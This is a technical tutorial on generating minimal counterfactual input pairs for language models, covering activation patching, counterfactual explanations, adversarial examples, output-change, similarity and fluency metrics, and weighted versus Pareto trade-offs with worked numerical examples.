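# Generating minimal counterfactual input pairs for language models

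## What a counterfactual input pair is and what it is for

A counterfactual input pair is a text and a slightly edited version of it that a language model responds to differently. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, use these pairs to find out which words in the input and which parts of the network a response depends on.

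One well-known pair, the running example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A model that has learned both facts continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome". With only the first prompt, a researcher couldn't tell whether "Paris" came from the landmark or from the words "is in", after which a model might name Paris by default. The second prompt rules out the default because only the landmark changes, and the answer changes with it. Since the answer depends on the landmark's name, the researcher can look for where in the network the name leads to a city. The pair leaves other questions open, such as whether "Eiffel" alone would have been enough.

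All this assumes that the model gives the two answers, which is worth checking. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 factual pairs of this kind, and OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) averaged only 49.0% accuracy on them.

### Reading a model's output

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a logit, a raw score for that token coming next. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, a toy model with three possible next tokens might give "Paris" a logit of 5, "Rome" 2 and "London" 1 after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

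The logit difference is the logit of one chosen answer minus the logit of another on the same input, here 5 − 2 = 3 for "Paris" over "Rome". A single logit means little because logits have an arbitrary baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to all of them would leave the output unchanged. Subtraction removes the baseline, along with the effect of anything in the network that raises the logits of all city names equally. Suppose the toy model gives "Paris" a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 4 after "The Colosseum is in". The logit difference is then −2, and the output change between the two inputs is 5.

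A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is never above zero, and lower values mean less likely tokens. In the first toy prompt, "Paris" has a log-probability of −0.07 and "Rome" has one of −3.07. The gap is again 3, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every logit.

Researchers also use log-probabilities to score whole texts. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability per token, and perplexity is its exponential. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the cross-entropy is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, as though the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If the second token is replaced by an odd word with probability 0.001 and the other probabilities stay the same, cross-entropy rises to 2.42 and perplexity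 to 11.2. One unlikely token can therefore quadruple the perplexity of a short text. This sensitivity is part of the reason researchers use perplexity as an automatic proxy for fluency, a practice that *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) documents across the field.

### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to connect a response to parts of the network, whereas comparing outputs only connects it to words. A language model computes in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. On any given input, each of these components produces a list of numbers called its activation. Patching copies an activation from the run on one input into the run on the other. In this setting, researchers call the original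 input the clean prompt and the edited input the corrupted prompt, although a good corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence.

Zhang and Nanda set out the procedure as three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of the components under study.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. **Patched run.** Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" once more, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved in the clean run. The later layers carry on from the overwritten value.

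If the patched run moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component matters for the answer. To say how much, researchers usually scale the logit difference (LD) by the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With the toy values above, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises the corrupted run's difference to 2 restores (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8 of the clean behaviour. The researcher repeats the third run for every head or layer of interest to map the components that matter.

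That map covers only what differs between the two prompts. A component that responds the same way to both never appears, however much the model's answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with three pairings for a prompt about the Colosseum. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark and the recall of its city. Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that register the language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates those that determine which attribute the model retrieves. The choice of edit therefore determines the research question, and it can also change the answer.

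Patching can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Copying clean into corrupted tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted into clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose component C produces the right answer only when A and B both deliver their input. Restoring A or B alone in the corrupted run does nothing because the other is still wrong, so the experiment finds only C. Damaging any one of the three in the clean run breaks the answer, so that experiment finds all three. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring finds all three and damaging finds only C.

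In many patching studies, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components that they claim produces a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test whether this subset is sufficient to produce the behaviour and do not claim that it is the smallest one that is.

According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the corrupted prompt in a pair should change the information that the model must use and preserve the surface structure as far as possible. The paper's pairs include logical expressions in which "or" becomes "and" and the truth value flips, sentences in which the giver and the receiver swap names, and multiple-choice questions with the answers reordered. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Rome is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of" and appends the same short list of permitted answers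 to both, so that the next tokens differ meaningfully.

Patching at a particular token position makes sense only if positions in the two prompts correspond, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs whose prompts have different token counts. Whether "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" have the same number of tokens depends on the model's tokenizer. The two outputs must also differ enough so that the denominator in the formula above is not close to zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a patching study of how models count characters, keeps a pair only if the correct answer's score is positive on the clean prompt and more than 0.5 higher than on the corrupted prompt.

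### Explaining a prediction by the smallest edit

The older use of pairs, counterfactual explanation, needs no access to the network's interior. It explains why a model gave one output rather than another by showing the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces the idea to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Sandra Wachter and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning in 2017. In Freiesleben's example, a bank's algorithm rejects a woman's loan application but would have accepted it if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan.

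For text, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write the definition as an optimisation problem. For an input *x*, a model *f* and a distance *d*, the counterfactual is

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

The counterfactual is the text nearest to the original that gets a different label. The distance is often the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Wang and colleagues give the example of "It is a fantastic moment", which a sentiment classifier labels positive. Replacing "fantastic" with "terrible" should flip the label, which shows the reader which word the prediction depended on.

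The counterfactual should be the nearest text to the original because, as Freiesleben argues, people mistake unnecessary changes for causes. Suppose a woman is refused a loan, and the alternative application has a higher salary and also changes her gender to male. She would conclude that her gender counted against her, even though the algorithm may ignore it. Similarly, if six words in a sentence are changed and only one affects the output, a reader would wrongly conclude that the other five mattered too.

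Even a good minimal edit gives only external evidence about a model. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models to edit inputs so that their own predictions would change, then had each model classify its edited text afresh. They regard the successful edits as useful evidence about behaviour but warn against treating them as direct access to a model's internal reasoning. Patching does intervene on a model's internals. It requires an edit that changes one relevant thing and keeps the two prompts aligned, even if the edited text is not the nearest one to the original.

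### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are images, such as a turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle. The search for one looks just like the search for a counterfactual explanation, since both aim to change the output while staying close to the original input. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) concludes that the two are formally equivalent and examines why only one of them seems to explain anything. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare popular methods of generating each and identify conditions under which they are equivalent.

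Freiesleben accepts that the same optimisation can yield both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but argues that they are different things. He imagines a classifier that is never wrong. It still has counterfactuals, since for an image of a 3 there is some nearest image that it correctly labels 9. It has no adversarial examples, because it misclassifies nothing. So an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. In the loan case, an applicant uses an adversarial example if they get the money by claiming two more pets than they have.

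This seems right, and it means that an automatic search for pairs can return adversarial examples, because the definition of a counterfactual doesn't exclude them. If the nearest text that changes the model's label is one the model misclassifies, the search will return it. Wang and colleagues therefore add the condition that an edit to text should ideally change a human reader's answer as well as the model's. Changing "fantastic" to "terrible" does this, as does changing "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum".

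There are many ways to make the other kind of edit to a language model's input, because the model processes tokens and an edit can change the tokens without changing the meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, lists twelve cases from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in which a correct answer turned wrong after a trivial change to the question, such as a doubled space, a typo or a confusable word ("their" for "there"). The answer options stayed the same, and a separate language model judged each pair of questions equivalent in meaning. Tran selected these twelve to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. Some evidence on frequency comes from swapping confusable words, which changed around fifty answers on each model. Average accuracy hardly moved for any model, because wrong answers that became right offset right answers that became wrong.

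A pair that differs only by a doubled space can show whether the model is fragile, but not which content it used to answer the question. Such a pair is also often useless for patching, because the extra space lengthens the token sequence and the positions after it no longer correspond.

### Three goals and how they conflict

In a good pair, the two texts differ only a little but produce very different outputs, and both are natural, meaning probable under the model. Each of these goals is easy to reach by giving up another.

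Suppose an automatic search for a large output change, free to use any tokens, rewrites "The Eiffel Tower is in" as "The Rome]] Italia is in". The logit of "Rome" may well rise sharply, but the two inputs now differ in more than their landmark, because the new one is no longer English. A patching experiment will pick out components that react to the broken text along with those that handle landmarks, and a reader who wants an explanation can't tell what the new string means. Partly for this reason, Zhang and Nanda prefer to swap in a similar name. Both prompts then remain in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the text on which the model was trained or the task is defined.

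The other two conflicts both appear in a worked example from *iFlip* (2026), a method in which a language model revises an edit over several rounds of feedback. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither (the label "neutral"). The premise is "Man in robe making designs on dirt ground" and the hypothesis is "A man making designs in the dirt outside". The classifier's label is neutral and the target is contradiction. The first attempt replaces "outside" with "outdoors". This edit is very small and very fluent, but the label stays neutral.

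The second attempt is "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors". This is good English, and the label flips to contradiction. But it is nearly worthless as an explanation, because the activity, the object and the place have all changed and any of them might have caused the flip. When a later round appended the original scene to the carpet sentence, the text became even longer and the label went back to neutral.

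Changing "man" to "woman" in the hypothesis would alter only one word, and the result would read naturally and, to most readers, contradict the premise. Finding out whether the classifier's label flips requires running it. Wang and colleagues observe that methods that stay closer to the original text typically flip fewer labels, so a flip is less likely here than in the carpet example.

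## Measuring the three goals and trading them off

Whether changing "man" to "woman" makes a better pair than the sentence about the carpet depends on how many more changed words researchers will accept to flip the label. Comparing such edits requires a score for each goal and a rule for combining the three scores. Each goal has several common measures, which can rank the same edits in opposite orders.

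### Output change

The crudest measure is whether the predicted label flips. Over a set of *N* pairs, the flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

As before, *f* is the model and *x′* is the edited version of *x*. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Some researchers count only flips to a chosen target label. This differs from counting any change of label only when there are more than two labels. For example, an edit meant to change "neutral" to "contradiction" can produce "entailment" instead, which counts as a flip only under the second rule. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), which introduced iFlip, uses both rules. iFlip stops editing once the target label appears, but the paper's reported flip rate counts any change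 of label.

Whether a label flips also depends on who or what assigns it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list human annotators, separately trained classifiers and votes among several models as possible judges. These judges can establish that the new text deserves a different label, but only the studied model's own prediction shows that its output changed.

A flip also has no size. An edit that moves the logit difference from 0.1 to −0.1 counts as much as one that moves it from 5 to −5, and an edit that moves it from 8 to 1 counts for nothing. Three other measures do have a size. Let *r* be the original answer ("Paris"), *r′* the alternative ("Rome"), *P* a probability and *z* a logit:

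$$\Delta_P = P(r \mid x) - P(r \mid x')$$

$$\Delta_{LD} = \left[z_r(x) - z_{r'}(x)\right] - \left[z_r(x') - z_{r'}(x')\right]$$

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(v \mid x)}{P(v \mid x')}$$

Three quantities measure how much the model's output changes: the fall in the original answer's probability, the change in the logit difference, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence compares the two output distributions over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

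The toy model with three possible next tokens gave "Paris", "Rome" and "London" logits of 5, 2 and 1 after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Suppose that three edits of this prompt produce the following results:

| Edited input | Logits (Paris, Rome, London) | Flip? | Fall in P(Paris) | Change in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | 2, 4, 1 | yes | 0.82 | 5 | 1.82 |
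| Big Ben is in | 2, 1, 4 | yes | 0.82 | 2 | 1.91 |
| an unreadable string | 1.5, 1, 1 | no | 0.48 | 2.5 | 0.55 |

The fall in probability is the same for the Colosseum and Big Ben because it doesn't depend on which answer replaces "Paris". It does depend heavily on how strongly the model favoured the original answer before the edit. With only two possible answers, moving the logit difference from 2 to −3 lowers the original answer's probability from 0.88 to 0.05. An equally large shift, from 8 to 3, lowers it only from 0.9997 to 0.95. A search that ranks edits by this fall in probability will therefore favour inputs on which the model was already undecided.

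Heimersheim and Nanda give similar figures for patching, where a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. A probability also can't fall below zero, so Zhang and Nanda warn that using it as the metric can hide components that make the right answer less likely.

Log-probability solves half of this problem. It keeps falling as an answer becomes less likely, but it barely changes while the answer's probability is close to 1. In the example shift from 8 to 3, it falls only from −0.0003 to −0.05.

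The logit difference gives both shifts a score of 5. Where metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, partly because a model's components add their contributions together, so each can easily raise the logit difference by a fixed amount. However, it covers only two answers. In the table, the unreadable string scores 2.5 by flattening the output without changing the model's answer, while the Big Ben edit, which changes the answer to "London", scores only 2. Patching has the same problem, because a patch that merely damages the model lowers the high logit of the incorrect answer, which looks like a recovery of the correct one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately.

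Another remedy is to compare the target with its strongest rival, whichever token that is. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, do this when they search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen token *g*:

$$\text{margin} = z_g(x') - \max_{v \neq g} z_v(x')$$

The margin is positive exactly when *g* is the most likely next token. With "Rome" as the target, the margin is 2 for the Colosseum, −3 for Big Ben and −0.5 for the unreadable string, so only the Colosseum passes.

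KL divergence requires no chosen answers, so it is useful when an edit has no single expected result, but it measures only how much the output changed, not which answers became more likely. It ranks Big Ben slightly above the Colosseum, which is the wrong order for a researcher who wants a pair that turns "Paris" into "Rome". It also rises when an edit shifts probability among tokens unrelated to the question, such as different ways of punctuating the answer.

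The order of the two inputs also matters, because the average weights each token by its probability under the first distribution. For the Colosseum, the divergence is 1.82 with the original prompt first and 2.24 with the edited prompt first. Zhang and Nanda put the clean run first in patching.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since each takes little compute compared with running the model. For a pair with two definite answers, the logit difference is the best main measure, and the margin is a good check on it. KL divergence is more useful for detecting whether an edit changed anything else.

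### Similarity

The edit distance usually counts words when a person will read the result. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers divide it by a length, but they don't all use the same one. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, divide by the length of the original, while Kalyvas and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1 to get a closeness score:

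$$d_{\text{orig}} = \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{|x|} \qquad\qquad \text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

The two formulas diverge when an edit adds a lot of text. If someone adds six words to a four-word sentence, the first formula gives 1.5, even though Ross and colleagues describe their measure as running from 0 to 1. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives 0.6, for a closeness of 0.4.

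Either kind of division can make a large edit look small. Ten changed words in a 200-word review give a distance of only 0.05, but they leave the reader with ten possible causes of the flip. The plain count is therefore more informative for explaining a single prediction, while the normalised distance is better for averaging over a dataset.

For patching, the relevant unit is the token. If both inputs have *n* tokens, the token-aligned substitution count is the number of positions at which they differ:

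$$s(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[t_i \neq t'_i\right]$$

When the lengths differ, the count has no clear meaning. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, offers two ways to enforce equal lengths. By default it drops every pair whose clean and corrupted prompts don't align. It can instead pad the corrupted prompt with neutral tokens. Dropping pairs leaves the remaining texts unchanged but shrinks the dataset, and may do so unevenly if, for example, rare names take more tokens than common ones. Padding keeps the pairs but adds words that nobody would have written.

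A third kind of measure tries to capture meaning. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *e* is

$$\cos(x, x') = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x')\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Wang, Wang and Feldhus use it to measure minimality, so a higher cosine counts as a smaller edit.

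The three measures can give very different results for a one-word edit. Inserting "not" after "will" in "The flight to Oslo will leave on time this evening" gives an edit distance of 1, or 0.1 after dividing by the ten words of the original. The token-aligned count is undefined because the edited text has an extra token. If the tokens are compared by position anyway, the first five match and all the later ones differ, assuming one token per word. The cosine probably stays close to 1 because both sentences are about the same flight on the same evening, even though the edit reverses the claim that it will leave on time.

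*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) provides some evidence for that guess about the cosine. In the text encoders of models that match images with captions, adding "not" to the name of a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. If the two embeddings are equally long, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. The shift is presumably smaller in a ten-word sentence.

The encoders did register the negation, since the shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. A single similarity score discards that information. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) links the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

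The paraphrases "It was a superb film" and "That movie was excellent" share only one word but mean almost the same thing, so their embeddings have a high cosine similarity even though the edit distance is large. A method that minimises only embedding distance can therefore rewrite a whole sentence while barely increasing that distance.

This makes small drops in cosine similarity hard to interpret. Wang, Wang and Feldhus report that iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% over its baselines, with 4.95% less similarity. If negating a phrase lowers the cosine by only about 5%, a drop that small may still involve a good deal of rewriting.

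Kalyvas and colleagues hold that no single distance captures textual similarity, and they report both closeness and cosine. For counterfactual pairs, cosine should carry less weight than closeness. The edit is supposed to change the meaning in one respect, so penalising changes in meaning, as cosine does, partly works against the goal. Edit distance is a good fit for explanations, and the token-aligned count for patching. Cosine is most useful for detecting edits that go off topic.

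With some planning, a pair can do well on all three measures. If the original is "The flight to Oslo will now leave on time this evening", replacing "now" with "not" changes one word and keeps the token count the same, if both words are single tokens. "Now" adds little to the meaning and is included mainly so that "not" can replace it.

### Fluency

Researchers can score fluency by a text's total log-probability, with each token conditioned on those before it, or by its cross-entropy, the per-token version:

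$$\ln P(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t'_i \mid t'_{<i}) \qquad\qquad CE(x') = -\frac{1}{n}\ln P(x')$$

A sentence's total log-probability depends on its length, because each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. A ten-token sentence that averages −3 per token has a total of −30. If "not" is inserted with a log-probability of −3 and the other tokens keep their probabilities, the total falls to −33 but the average stays at −3 (a cross-entropy of 3). A search that uses the total is therefore biased toward deleting words over inserting them, regardless of how fluent the results are. This is a good reason to use the per-token average when edits can change the length.

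Averaging, however, dilutes the effect of a bad edit in a long text. Suppose replacing a word with an odd one lowers the text's total log-probability by 10. In a ten-token sentence, the average cross-entropy rises by a noticeable 1. In the film reviews on which Ross and colleagues tested their method, which average about 230 tokens, it rises by only 0.04. A good fluency score for a long text is therefore weak evidence that the edited words fit. When the original and edited texts have the same length, comparing their total log-probabilities avoids the problem, because the difference is 10 however long the texts are.

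A researcher can also judge the edited text by its cross-entropy alone or by the change from the original. To set an absolute limit, Thompson and colleagues measured twelve-token stretches of the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found an average cross-entropy of 3.7 under the language model Pythia-12B, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat prompts below about 6, roughly two standard deviations above the average, as within the normal range. Longer texts need a stricter limit. A model has little context for the first few tokens and predicts them poorly, so the average usually falls as a text gets longer.

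Ross and colleagues instead measure how much an edit changes the text's predictability. They mask each token in turn, have the language model T5 predict it from the words on both sides, and average the losses. Their score is the edited text's average loss divided by the original's. They aim for a ratio of 1, which means the edited text is as predictable as the original.

An absolute limit and a ratio to the original fail in different cases. Suppose a one-word edit raises a legal clause's cross-entropy from 5.9 to 6.1. An absolute limit of 6 rejects the edit, although the clause is almost as natural as before. The same limit accepts an edit that raises a nursery rhyme's cross-entropy from 1.5 to 3.5, although the edit has clearly broken the rhyme. A ratio handles both cases correctly, but it also accepts a small edit to an original that was already gibberish. When a researcher compares several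 edits of one original, subtracting the original's cross-entropy doesn't change the ranking, because it is the same for every edit.

The studied model's own cross-entropy is the most direct test of whether an input is ordinary for *that model*, which is what matters in patching. But a classifier that outputs only labels gives no probability for the text, so researchers who explain classifiers have to score fluency with another model. Ross and colleagues use T5 for this, and Wang, Wang and Feldhus use GPT-2.

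A second model is a useful check even when the studied model can score the text. A search that lowers the studied model's cross-entropy can end up with a string that the model wrongly assigns a high probability, and the same model's score can't reveal the error. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B as both the studied model and the scorer, but found that larger scoring models led to prompts that were easier for people to understand.

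Scoring with another model has its own biases. An older model such as GPT-2 may give a low probability to a natural sentence about something more recent. Wang and colleagues also report in their survey that methods that use GPT-2 to discard bad candidates often beat unfiltered methods on fluency. If GPT-2 also does the scoring, part of that advantage comes from using the same model for both.

### Why very low cross-entropy can mean repetition

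Lower cross-entropy means that text is more predictable, which does not always make it better. Suppose a four-token phrase is repeated twice and has an average cross-entropy of 5 per token on its first appearance, 1 on its second and 0.2 on its third, because the model can predict each copy from the earlier ones. The average over the twelve tokens is (20 + 4 + 0.8) / 12 = 2.07, far below the 3.7 of ordinary text, although the result is not fluent. Famous quotations and standard legal notices can also score low if the model has memorised them.

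Repetition can also serve the output goal. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model produce a chosen word, the search often repeated that word several times, until they banned the word from the prompt. Once the pattern is established, each further copy adds little cross-entropy, so penalizing cross-entropy does little to prevent repetition.

A lower limit on cross-entropy is one safeguard, and Ross and colleagues' target ratio of 1 has a similar effect. Another is to measure repetition directly. *MetaKE* (2026), a study of how to change the facts stored in a model, scores the model's generated text by the entropy of its two-word and three-word sequences. For sequences *g* that make up a share *q* of the text, the entropy is

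$$H = -\sum_{g} q(g) \log_2 q(g)$$

A twelve-token text with no repetition has eleven different two-token sequences and an entropy of 3.46 bits. A four-token phrase repeated three times has only four different sequences and an entropy of 1.98 bits. The same calculation works for an edited input, but the result is again most useful when compared with the original's, since a chorus or a list may repeat itself for good reason.

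### One objective for three goals

A search needs some way of deciding that one edit is better than another. The most common approach is to combine the measures into a single score:

$$J(x') = \Delta(x, x') - \alpha\, d(x, x') - \lambda\, CE(x')$$

Here Δ is the output change, *d* is the distance between the two texts, and α and λ are weights the researcher chooses. The formula combines the published objectives. Thompson and colleagues maximise the activation of a chosen part of the model minus λ times the cross-entropy. They need no distance term because their prompts start from random tokens, with no original text to stay close to. Wang and colleagues describe methods that minimise the distance plus a weighted penalty for missing the target label, and note that researchers can add a term for fluency.

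The weights set how much Δ must increase to justify each additional edit or rise in cross-entropy. If Δ is in logits and *d* counts edited words, then α = 1 means that each additional edit must increase Δ by at least one logit, and λ = 1 means the same for each rise of 1 in cross-entropy. The effect of a given weight depends on the units. If a researcher replaces the logit difference with a probability, which can change by at most 1, then with α = 1 even a single edit is not worthwhile.

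The formula also rewards output change without limit, which not every purpose requires. *Why Are You Wrong?* (2025) looks for small edits to descriptions of 3D objects that make a model pick out the right object. Its objective rewards gains in confidence only until the model's choice flips. After that, only similarity affects the score. This cap suits explanations, where a flip is enough. In patching, a larger gap between the two outputs makes partial effects easier to measure, so some reward beyond the flip makes sense.

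### Six candidates for one original

An invented example shows how the rules for choosing an edit differ. A search has produced six edits of the same original. For each edit, the table gives the output change in logits, the number of edited words, the cross-entropy of the edited text, and the score *J* for four choices of the weights (α, λ). The best score for each choice of weights is in bold.

| Candidate | Output change | Edits | Cross-entropy | *J* at (1, 1) | *J* at (1, 0.1) | *J* at (4, 1) | *J* at (0.5, 1) |
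|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | **0.5** | 3.65 | −5.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 6.5 | −1.5 | **4.35** | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 1.64 | **−4.6** | −1.1 |
| D | 9 | 6 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 2.66 | −18.4 | **2.6** |
| E | 2.5 | 2 | 4.0 | −3.5 | 0.1 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| F | 7 | 4 | 3.45 | −0.45 | 2.655 | −12.45 | 1.55 |

We can discard candidate E because A changes the output more with the same number of edits and has a lower cross-entropy. A therefore dominates E, meaning that it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. C also dominates E. No candidate dominates A, B, C, D or F, so these five form the Pareto frontier.

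The weights determine which candidate scores highest. With both at 1, it is A. Reducing λ to 0.1 lowers the penalty for unnatural text, so B scores highest despite its high cross-entropy. Raising α to 4 increases the penalty for each edit, so C scores highest with a single edit, despite its small effect. With α at 0.5, the penalty is low enough for D to score highest with six edits.

The winner changes abruptly as the weights vary. With λ at 1, D wins when α is below 0.775, A wins between 0.775 and 3.1, and C wins above that. A heavier penalty on cross-entropy can also select an unexpected edit. With α at 1, raising λ above 10 makes D the winner, because its cross-entropy is 0.1 lower than A's and, at that weight, the small difference outweighs D's four extra edits.

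F never wins, and no choice of weights can change that. The point halfway between A and D has an output change of 7.5, 4 edits and a cross-entropy of 3.45. F has the same number of edits and the same cross-entropy, but an output change of only 7. Because *J* is a weighted sum, the halfway point always scores exactly the average of A and D:

$$\frac{J(A) + J(D)}{2} = J(F) + 0.5$$

At least one of A and D must therefore score at least 0.5 higher than F. This holds even though no actual text sits at the halfway point, because F is compared with A and D themselves. With (1, 1), for example, A and D average 0.05 and F scores −0.45.

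Hard constraints can select F. If the researcher allows at most 4 edits and a cross-entropy of at most 4, B and D drop out, and F has the largest output change of the remaining candidates. Hard constraints and weighted sums are therefore not interchangeable for text. Wang and colleagues explain how researchers convert the constrained definition of a counterfactual into a weighted sum so they can optimise it by gradient descent. When the number of possible texts is limited, that conversion can make some of the constrained solutions impossible to find.

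F is the right choice only if the limits have a reason behind them. A hard limit doesn't penalize edits that stay within it, so F beats A by one logit despite needing two more edits. With a penalty of half a logit per edit, D scores higher than F, because it gains three logits over A with four more edits. The requirement of equal token length in patching has such a reason, because two prompts either align or they don't. A limit of four edits is more arbitrary, and lowering it to three would replace F with A.

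The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation requires the label to change and minimises the distance from the original input. Suppose the model favours the original answer by 5 logits, so that an output change above 5 flips the label. A, B, D and F all flip it. A and B need the fewest edits, at two each, so both satisfy the definition, even though B is much less natural. If output change is measured by whether the label flips instead of by the logit difference, A dominates B, because B's only advantage was one additional logit.

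The cap in *Why Are You Wrong?* has a similar effect. If the reward for output change stops increasing at 5 logits, A scores highest at three of the four weight settings in the table, and C still scores highest at (4, 1). A is therefore a robust choice for an explanation. B and D scored highest earlier because the objective rewarded more output change than a reader needs to see a flip.

Another method, lexicographic ordering, ranks the goals and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) proposes a method based on it. If a flip comes first, then few edits, then low cross-entropy, A wins. If cross-entropy comes before edits, D wins because its cross-entropy is 0.05 lower than F's and 0.1 lower than A's, even though it has two more edits than F and four more than A. A strict ranking needs no weights,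 but it lets a negligible gain on one goal override any loss on the next.

A researcher can also keep the whole Pareto frontier and choose a trade-off later. The same 2025 paper describes MOC (Dandl et al., 2020), which searches by Pareto dominance. Its objectives include changing the label, staying near the original and staying near a training example, which correspond closely to output change, similarity and fluency.

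The frontier can also include more than one kind of distance. *P²CE* (2026), which deals with numerical and categorical features, treats the average size of the changes and the number of changed features as separate objectives. For text, edit distance and cosine distance could likewise be separate objectives. But with more objectives, a candidate is less likely to dominate another, so the frontier grows and the researcher has more candidates to choose from.

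Thompson and colleagues build their frontier with weights. They found no reliable way to pick λ in advance, since the best value depends on how fluent a reader wants the text to be and on the part of the model under study. They therefore run the search with eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and keep the best prompt for each. This selection would miss a candidate placed like F, but it still gives the researcher a range of prompts to compare.

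Comparing the options can make the decision fairly easy. In one search for prompts that make the model say "dog", the margin rose by 4.8 logits as perplexity increased from 72 to 208, but by only 1.4 more as perplexity increased to 18,840. Few researchers would accept a 90-fold increase in perplexity for 1.4 logits, but they could hardly have known where the gains would shrink before running the search.

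## Building pairs from templates or by prompting a language model

A researcher who already suspects which words an answer depends on can write a template instead of searching for an edit. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "The [landmark] is in", which the researcher fills with two landmarks in different cities. If they don't know which words matter, or if their texts are too varied to share a template, they can ask a language model to write the edited version. Both methods usually produce text that reads well, but the edit may not change the studied model's output, and if it does, a smaller edit might have been enough.

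### Swapping tokens in a template

Zhang and Nanda call the basic technique symmetric token replacement. The researcher replaces the key tokens of a prompt with the same number of related tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Both prompts are ordinary sentences, so either can serve as the clean one. The main alternative is to add random noise to the model's representation of the key tokens, which doesn't produce a second prompt.

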